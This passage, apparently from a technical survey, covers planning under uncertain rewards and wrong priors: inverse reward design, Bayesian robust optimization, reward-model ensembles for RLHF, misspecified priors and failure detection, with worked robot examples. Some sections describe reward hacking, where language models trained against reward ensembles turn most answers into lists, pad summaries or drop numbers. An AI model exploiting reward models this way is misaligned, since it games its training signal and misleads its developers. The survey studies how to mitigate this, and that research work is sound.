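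Planning for the worst reward is difficult because rewards have no natural zero. Adding 100 to every route's score under one candidate reward doesn't change how it ranks the routes, but that reward will then never be the worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting the zero at the average behaviour in training, which makes the robot prefer familiar terrain. They also found it safer to pick the worst reward separately for each square than once for the whole route. Picking per square is more pessimistic, like the rectangular adversary of the previous section, but it works with a small sample of rewards because each danger only has to appear in one of them. Picking once for the whole route requires a single sampled reward that contains every danger.

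The same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method also assumes that the designers noticed what happened in training. If the training house had a shower and the robot stood in it all day, the method would treat this as evidence that the designers wanted it there.

Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written. One approximation treats the written reward as k demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in training. The experiments assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, but *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only that the agent can do approximate Bayesian inference over the possible true rewards.

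### Asking before acting

If the robot can ask about the lava, it may not need to plan for the worst. With p = 0.1, the shortcut averages −6. A robot that asks first can take the shortcut if the lava is harmless and the detour if it is not, which averages 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−8) = −2.6. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the penalty for asking is less than 3.4. Listening is worthwhile in the Tiger problem by the same calculation.

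Researchers study this situation as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the machine updates its belief about the person's goal after each of the person's actions. What an action reveals depends on what the person would have done with a different goal, so the machine needs a model of the person's whole policy. Computation has also been a problem, and according to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies mostly used small grids with about ten possible rewards or fewer.

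### Weighing the average against the worst rewards

When the agent cannot ask, planning for the single worst reward may be too cautious. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the designer choose a compromise:

score = λ × average return + (1 − λ) × average return over the worst fraction ε of rewards

The second term is the CVaR from the previous section, applied to possible rewards instead of possible environments. In the lava example with p = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the shortcut scores −6λ − 42(1 − λ) and the detour scores −8, so the robot takes the shortcut only if λ is above 0.94. With ε = 0.5, the shortcut's worst half averages −10, so the threshold falls to 0.5.

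For a fixed reward, a policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the time it spends on each multiplied by the reward there. This makes the problem a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently and which needs no rectangularity assumption. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

One test used a factory machine that passes through four stages of ageing. Leaving the machine alone is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive, especially late in its life. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced parts, but with λ = 0 and ε = 0.01, it sometimes replaced them in the second and third stages and always in the fourth.

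In another test, a demonstrator crossed only white squares, so the penalty for red squares remained uncertain. Surprisingly, the policy with λ = 0, which is as cautious as possible about its return, took a shortcut through a red square. It did so because white squares also carried a high penalty in the worst cases, which made a long detour risky too. When Brown and colleagues instead measured each policy's return relative to the demonstrator's, the cautious policy avoided red squares.

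The linear program needs a list of states and known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) remove both requirements in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. In each training round, they run the current policy, score the same episodes under every candidate reward, and find the rewards under which the policy does worst. These rewards count more in the policy-gradient update. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, rewards in the worst 5% get 21 times as much weight, relative to their probability, as the others. The method needs more computation but no extra experience.

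In a navigation task, a grey area was worth 5 on average but had a 5% chance of being worth −500. Policies with a high λ went straight through it, while those with a low λ went around it. With λ = 0, training became unstable, and the resulting policy did worse than the λ = 0.2 policy both on average and in the bad case.

In one test, a simulated robot arm learned from five comparisons between demonstrations that never entered a certain region of the environment. The belief about the reward therefore allowed any weight from −1 to +1 for that region. Both the most likely reward and the average reward happened to give it a positive weight.

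| Reward used in training | Steps in the unknown region | Steps at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Average over the belief | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| Average and worst tenth, λ = 0.15 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The cautious arm reached its target while avoiding the region, but avoiding the region is a success only if the region is bad. In an earlier test with the same arm, the prior gave the region an 80% chance of carrying a bonus. The results also come from only three training runs per method. Brown and colleagues say that their approach does not guarantee safety.

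### Several reward models instead of one

For open-ended tasks such as giving advice, developers of language models often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. A single reward model gives a score but no measure of how uncertain that score is. A common remedy is to train an ensemble of reward models with different random seeds and use the differences between their scores as a rough measure of uncertainty.

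Averaging the members' scores reduces errors that differ between them. If each error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average over K members has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / K).

Averaging five ensemble members with independent errors reduces the error variance from σ² to 0.2σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6σ², and adding more members cannot bring it below 0.5σ². Taking the lowest score instead is also less effective when members share errors. If each of five members overrates a bad answer 10% of the time, all five do so once in 100,000 times when their errors are independent, but one time in ten when they all make the same error.

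Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of combining scores are all versions of one formula:

effective reward = −β log( average of e^(−r/β) )

A large β gives the mean and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, another common rule. Suppose that eight of ten members give an answer a score of 2 and the other two give it −1:

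| β | Full formula | Mean minus variance / 2β |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −1.80 |

In the last row, the simpler rule gives a score below every member's. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles, which contain too little information for anything more elaborate. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71%. If all the members give the same wrong score, the variance is zero and every version of the formula returns that score.

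### When the members share an error

Early results were encouraging. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used several reward models to score many answers and selected the best one. The true reward never fell when each answer was scored by the lowest of the models' scores, or by their mean minus a variance penalty. It did fall when answers were scored by the plain mean and 25% of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules needed a small KL penalty to prevent the decline completely.

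In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human preferences instead of synthetic labels and reached a less favourable conclusion. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five separately pretrained networks. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but often disagreed about new answers. On two of the tasks, two models from different pretrained networks disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

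Pretraining the reward models differently improved results on a summarisation task. Summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat the original model's summaries 85.3% of the time, as judged by a still larger reward model. Choosing summaries by the average score of five reward models raised this to 87.3% when the models shared the same pretraining and 90% when their pretraining differed. Using the lowest of the five scores generally worked less well than using the average.

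But after reinforcement learning, even the more diverse ensembles led to strange behaviour. In one data set, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against an ensemble, about half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward models judged factual accuracy instead, summaries became short and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. All the reward models in the ensemble favoured these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the language model's outputs far from the reward models' data, where the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

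### Newer estimates of uncertainty

Large ensembles take a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for measures of uncertainty that take less. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) computes an approximate belief over a small set of weights added to a single reward model, and uses the uncertainty in that belief when choosing the best of several answers. A simpler version keeps a belief only over the weights of the last layer, which multiply the features that the network extracts from the answer.

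With one feature of size z and a prior standard deviation of 1 for its weight, the uncertainty in the score is |z| / √(1 + n), where n is the number of comparisons in which the two answers differed by one unit in that feature. After 99 such comparisons, it is 0.1|z|. If the feature never differed, the uncertainty stays at |z| however much data there is. The uncertainty can therefore flag unfamiliar answers, which is an advantage over an ensemble whose members all extrapolate alike. However, it shrinks with each such comparison even when people judge poorly. If people consistently prefer answers that merely sound confident, the model will give such answers high scores with little uncertainty.

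*RewardUQ* (2026) compares this method with three others, including two kinds of ensemble, and finds that none is consistently best. Starting from a network already trained to judge answers often matters more than the choice of method. Larger models gain less than expected, apparently because they are more overconfident. The comparison does not test whether any method prevents reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

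Other recent work does use uncertainty in training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward wherever the members of an ensemble, or the human annotators, disagree. It reports 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in small grid worlds, and almost no safety violations with up to 30% noise in the annotations. The method can detect such noise because it makes annotators disagree, but it would miss a mistake that everyone makes. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives each score a calibrated range and uses that range in GRPO, without needing an ensemble. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles reduce reward hacking, which is consistent with the partial gains that Eisenstein and colleagues measured.

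*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that being cautious while training a reasoning model on fixed data, by keeping it closer to its reference model, can increase reward hacking when the model later trains on its own answers.

### What the evidence cannot separate

All these methods assume that the evidence can distinguish the candidate rewards, which it cannot do in the lava example. A designer who puts the probability that lava is harmful at 10% and maximises expected return sends the robot through it. One who puts it at 20% chooses the detour, and so does one who keeps 10% but sets λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. All three have seen the same training run, and more runs on the same map would not settle their disagreement. In the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, a Bayesian agent can remain in a bad state indefinitely for the same reason.

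*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out, for several kinds of evidence, which rewards cannot be told apart even with unlimited data. This ambiguity is harmless if all these rewards lead to the same outcomes. Not knowing which of the two values for lava is correct is harmless on the training map, but not on the map where the robot will work.

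*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a fixed starting distribution and fixed transition probabilities, demonstrations leave the reward ambiguous in two ways. They do not determine the rewards of anything the demonstrator never does, and they cannot reveal potential shaping, which changes the reward of each step by the difference between a number attached to the current state and the expected number attached to the next. Over a whole episode, these changes cancel except for an amount fixed by the starting state, so they do not affect which policy is best. But the expected number depends on the transition probabilities, so a reward learned on dry floors can contain shaping that no longer cancels on wet tiles, which makes the reward wrong there.

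*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin et al., 2026) shows that even unlimited feedback from one environment leaves some ambiguity about the reward, which feedback from other environments can reduce. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations rule out the most rewards, because each one implies that many alternative actions were no better. With unlimited feedback, comparisons rule out more than demonstrations, because people can also compare two routes that no good driver would take. The paper's teaching method first picks environments that reveal different things about the reward, then chooses feedback within them that uses little of the budget. With the same budget, it led to much lower regret in new environments than spreading the feedback evenly.

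This analysis assumes that people never make mistakes in their feedback and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Under those assumptions, one comparison would be enough in the lava example, because a person's preference for the detour over the shortcut would rule out a value of 0 for lava. But the designer has to include a map with lava among the questions, and the designer's original mistake was not thinking of lava.

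## When the real environment is missing from the belief

A Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average return over environments drawn from the prior, but Dimitrakakis points out that it need not be the best policy for the true environment. In the three-house example, policy C (test the floor's grip, then choose a speed) averages 7, which is 3 below the highest return of 10, so its return in a house with probability p is at most 3/p below 10. With p = 1/3, this guarantees a return of at least 1, but with p = 0.01 it guarantees only −290. A house with probability zero doesn't affect the average, so the average gives no lower bound on the return there.

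### A floor that passes the test

Suppose there is a fourth house with waxed wood. At the low speed of the grip test, waxed wood behaves like ordinary wood, but at full speed the robot skids as it would on wet tiles. Driving fast (policy A) returns −5 there. Policy C returns −6, because the test subtracts 1 from the return and the robot passes it, drives fast and skids. Driving slowly (policy B) still returns 4.

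To see what happens to the belief, suppose the test consists of three readings, with these probabilities:

| | Wood | Carpet | Wet tiles | Waxed wood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reading looks like wood | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| The robot skids at full speed | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The prior gives equal probability to the first three houses and none to the waxed house. In the waxed house, all three readings will probably look like wood, and Bayes' rule then gives wood a probability of 98.9%. The robot drives fast and skids. After the skid, wood still has a probability of 97.4%, because wet tiles would almost never have produced those readings. If the robot repeats the test the next morning with the same result, the probability of wood rises to 99.99%.

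Suppose the designer had given waxed wood a probability of 1%. The robot would still drive fast on the first day, but after the skid it would raise that probability to 73% and slow down. Only a much higher prior probability would prevent the first skid. If waxed wood has probability p and the other houses share the rest equally, policy C averages 7 − 13p over a single trip, which is better than policy B's 4 until p reaches 23%.

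### Wrong weights that data can correct

Researchers call a small prior probability for the truth a "grain of truth". Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) note in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* that, over a very long horizon, Bayesian algorithms should converge to the best policy even if this probability is vanishingly small.

This works only if the agent collects the evidence. Suppose a robot earns 0.1 per step in the kitchen and would earn 1 per step in the hall. Its prior assigns 9% probability to this being true and 91% to the hall trapping it forever with no reward. Going to the hall then has an expected reward of 0.09 per step, so the robot stays in the kitchen and never learns about the hall.

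*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) calls such priors dogmatic and shows that they can keep a Bayesian agent repeating any action with a nonzero expected reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the result to agents that treat their own choices as evidence about the world. For any deterministic policy, there are beliefs under which the agent would take departing from the policy as strong evidence that it lives in a low-reward world, so it never departs.

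### Too little time to learn

Even when data would eventually correct the prior, the task may end first. Simchowitz and colleagues measure the error in the prior by its total variation distance from the right one, TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. They prove that, over H steps, posterior sampling with the wrong prior loses at most

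2 × H² × TV × B

in expected total reward, compared with posterior sampling with the right prior. B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two actions. The loss is an average over environments drawn from the right prior.

In the proof, the two versions of the algorithm choose differently at any one step with probability at most 2 × TV. Over H steps, their runs diverge with probability at most 2H × TV, and a run that diverges loses at most B × H. Multiplying these limits gives a bound of 2 × B × H² × TV. With TV = 0.001 and B = 1, the bound is 0.2 for ten steps and 20 for a hundred. At 500 steps it equals the largest possible loss and is no longer informative.

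The H² factor is unavoidable for posterior sampling. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a problem with very many actions, including one that reveals the best of the others. With the right prior, the algorithm tries the revealing action with a small probability at each step, but with the wrong prior it never does, because that action isn't the best in any environment it can sample. The loss is about H² × TV / 2, or 5 in the hundred-step case.

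A Bayes-optimal policy would take the revealing action to gain information, and its loss grows only in proportion to the horizon. Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022) prove in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* that the average cost of the best policy for a wrong prior is at most 4 × C × H × TV higher than that of the best policy for the right one, where C is the largest cost per step. With C = 1, this is 0.4 in the hundred-step case. Changing the prior changes any policy's average cost by at most 2 × C × H × TV, and the bound is twice this because it compares two policies.

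Neither bound helps with the waxed house. If the robot always works there and its prior excludes that house, the total variation distance is 1 and both bounds exceed the largest possible loss.

A short horizon does more harm when evidence is rare. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a choice between two actions that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. In risky worlds, the 0.7 action also occasionally brings a penalty of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, median regret was 9.6 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior and 609.6 for an agent whose prior gave risky worlds a probability of 1%.

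The reported figures imply 100 choices per run and a 1% chance of the large loss each time the agent takes the trapped action. The action therefore loses 9.6 on average, so the misinformed agent typically took it about 63 times and the well-informed agent once. The misinformed agent's catastrophe rate was 65%, and the catastrophe itself was its clearest evidence that the prior was wrong.

### What a belief converges to when every model is wrong

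If the prior excludes the true environment, the belief tends to settle on the candidate whose predictions are closest to the true environment's, as measured by the KL divergence of the true probabilities from the candidate's. For a day of testing and then driving fast in the waxed house, the divergence is 3.8 for wood, 7.1 for wet tiles and 7.3 for carpet. A robot that repeats this routine therefore becomes increasingly certain that the floor is wood and gets a reward of about −6 a day indefinitely.

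Wet tiles are a worse match for the house, but a robot that believed in them would slow down. The KL divergence depends on every observation, whether or not it matters for the decision. Without the grip test, the skids alone would make wet tiles the closest candidate, so a robot that runs the test ends up worse off than one that never does.

More data cannot remove the error caused by leaving the real environment out of the belief. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends a regret bound to wrong model classes and measures the misspecification by the smallest average KL divergence that any candidate achieves. This minimum depends on the candidates, not on the amount of data.

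The agent's actions also determine which data it sees, so the closest candidate can depend on those actions. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, analyse this for posterior sampling with two actions and two wrong models. Data from an action favour the model with the smaller KL divergence for that action. If the models recommend different actions, there are three possibilities. In the examples below, the true mean rewards of the two actions are 2 and 1, with normally distributed noise of variance 1.

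| Case | Model X predicts | Model Y predicts | Long-run belief | Loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model fits the action it recommends | 2 and 0 | 0 and 1 | X or Y, by chance | 0 or 1 |
| One model fits both actions better | 1.4 and 1.5 | 5 and −1 | X | 1 |
| Each model fits the other's action | 4 and 1 | 2 and 3 | Never settles | 0.5 |

In the middle row, X is closer to the truth for both actions but ranks the worse action higher. Dai and colleagues list a loss of zero for this case because they consider only a dominant model that recommends the better action.

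The last case can arise in pricing. Suppose a shop thinks that raising its price by 1 loses one sale, when it actually loses 1.5. The shop has two models. The optimistic one predicts 12 − price sales and recommends a price of 6, while the pessimistic one predicts 8 − price and recommends 4. Actual sales average 12.5 − 1.5 × price. At a price of 6, the models predict 6 and 2 sales and the average is 3.5, which is closer to the pessimistic prediction. At a price of 4, they predict 8 and 4 and the average is 6.5, which is closer to the optimistic one. The shop therefore keeps switching between the two prices however much data it collects, although average revenue is 26 at the lower price and 21 at the higher one. Dai and colleagues prove that a firm that overestimates its customers' sensitivity to price cannot get into this cycle, but it may settle permanently on the wrong price.

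### Widening the prior

The obvious remedy is a prior that covers more environments. Rizvi and Tomar (2026) measured the drawbacks of this in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, using a second simulator in place of the real environment. The task was to swing up a pendulum twice as heavy and one and a half times as long as the designer assumed.

| Training | Return on the real pendulum |
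|---|---|
| Assumed mass and length | −771 |
| Wide range that includes the true values | −749 |
| Values estimated from 10 test runs | −344 |
| Values estimated from 50 test runs | −337 |

Including the real pendulum in the range hardly helped, because a single policy for the whole range was mediocre on every pendulum. But these policies kept no belief and could not adapt to the pendulum they were controlling.

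*Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (Iannotta, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test that varied gravity and a pendulum's length and mass. A policy without any estimate of these scored −575. One that inferred a description of the pendulum from its recent movements scored −382, about the same as a policy that received the true values (−384). A wide prior therefore lowers the score much less when the agent can work out where in the range its environment lies.

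They then moved from simulation to a real robot arm pushing boxes with uneven weight. These are the average success rates over three training runs:

| Policy | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| No estimate | 68% | 32% |
| Estimates of mass, friction and centre of mass | 67% | 33% |
| Learned description, trained to predict movement | 78% | 48% |

The real boxes' masses were well inside the simulated range, so much of the drop probably comes from features the simulator lacks. An estimator that can report only mass, friction and centre of mass has to attribute every discrepancy to one of them, which may be why the explicit estimates did not help. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise warns that neither narrow nor broad ranges cover contact effects missing from the simulator, and concludes that engineers must test transfer directly on the real system. *Trajectory-based actuator identification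 via differentiable simulation* (2026) adds that overly broad ranges can make policies too cautious and slow their training.

Rizvi and Tomar also advise measuring first only when the simulator can match reality once its parameters are right. When the assumed values were further off and no measurements were taken, a wider range did help.

Designers can also widen a prior learned from example tasks. Rimon and colleagues place a small bump of probability around each example, so that similar tasks get some probability too. Adding this to VariBAD improved its results on unseen tasks. But the number of examples needed rises steeply with the number of parameters. For a smooth prior, halving their bound on the error takes about 8 times as many examples with one parameter and about 4,000 times as many with ten. *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) also widens its learned prior to guard against errors in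 estimating it.

### Noticing that no model predicts well

Bayes' rule compares the candidate environments only with one another. Rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 discards the fact that all of them predicted badly. A robot can keep this information by recording the probability that its whole belief assigned to each observation.

In the waxed house, the grip readings are unremarkable, but the first skid had a predicted probability of about 1%. That alone is weak evidence that the model is wrong, because even with a perfect model, a robot that raised an alarm at every outcome in the least likely 1% would raise about ten in 1,000 steps. Two skids in two days would have a predicted probability of about 1 in 10,000, which would justify an alarm. The robot would then stop after two accidents, whereas its belief alone would never make it stop.

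Designers can run a similar check before training. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, recommends comparing real observations with the range of simulated ones, or fitting a probability model to the simulated data and checking whether the real data are exceptionally unlikely under it. But *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) points out that a wrong model can pass such tests, and that a discrepancy they detect may not affect the quantity of interest. In the extreme case in the first row of the two-action table, an agent that settles on Y predicts that action's reward perfectly, so no check of its predictions will reveal that the other action gives twice the reward.

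Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, study the same difficulty in machines with worn parts. If the current policy never uses a faulty joint, its observations have exactly the same distribution as those of a healthy robot. Their agent therefore spends a limited budget on test movements to find the fault and estimate how much strength remains. For each possible task, it then calculates a lower bound on its return,

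bound = predicted mean − √((1 − α)/α) × predicted standard deviation,

where α is the accepted probability of error. If the bound is too low, a safe fallback policy takes over. With α = 0.1, the bound is three standard deviations below the mean.

The bound is valid only if the model is valid. After the grip test in the waxed house, the robot's belief would give a bound of about 9.4 for driving fast, but the true return is −5.

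Detectors can also raise false alarms for systematic reasons. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that learned models' errors tend to grow late in an episode, so a detector that compares later errors with earlier ones may flag this normal trend as a fault. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that even after a correct alarm, the designer may not know what to change. The robot can still hand control to a simpler controller. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a system that calculates which states are reachable in the near future and switches to a safety controller if any are unsafe. This can prevent an accident only if the calculation identifies the danger in time.

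### A worst-case margin around the belief

Caution based on the belief gives little protection when the belief omits the real environment. After the grip test, driving fast has an average return of 9.97 over the worst tenth of the robot's belief, so a risk-averse robot would also drive fast. Song and colleagues' use of low quantiles has the same limitation, because the method becomes less cautious as data accumulate and its analysis assumes that the prior covers the true environment.

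Aryal and colleagues use a margin that does not shrink. Their agent is based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory that separates uncertainty an agent can assign probabilities to from uncertainty it can't. The agent keeps ordinary probabilities for which action pays more, but assigns none to whether the world is risky, and chooses the action with the best worst-case expected reward. In the mostly risky worlds, its median regret was 9.6, the same as with the right prior. When only 1% of worlds were risky, its regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior. It almost always chose the action that pays 0.3 over the one that pays 0.7. This agent also needed the designer to list the risky world as a possibility.

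The designer can cover an unlisted house by allowing every listed house to be somewhat worse than its model, as in a robust Markov decision process. Suppose the robot plans for a chance of skidding up to m higher than modelled. Raising this chance from 0.01 to 0.9 lowers the return from driving fast by 15, so a margin of m = 0.1 lowers it by about 1.7. That margin protects the robot against small modelling errors, but the robot slows down on waxed wood only if m is above about 0.36. With a margin that large, it also drives slowly on ordinary wood and carpet, and its average return over the three expected houses drops from 7 to at most 4.
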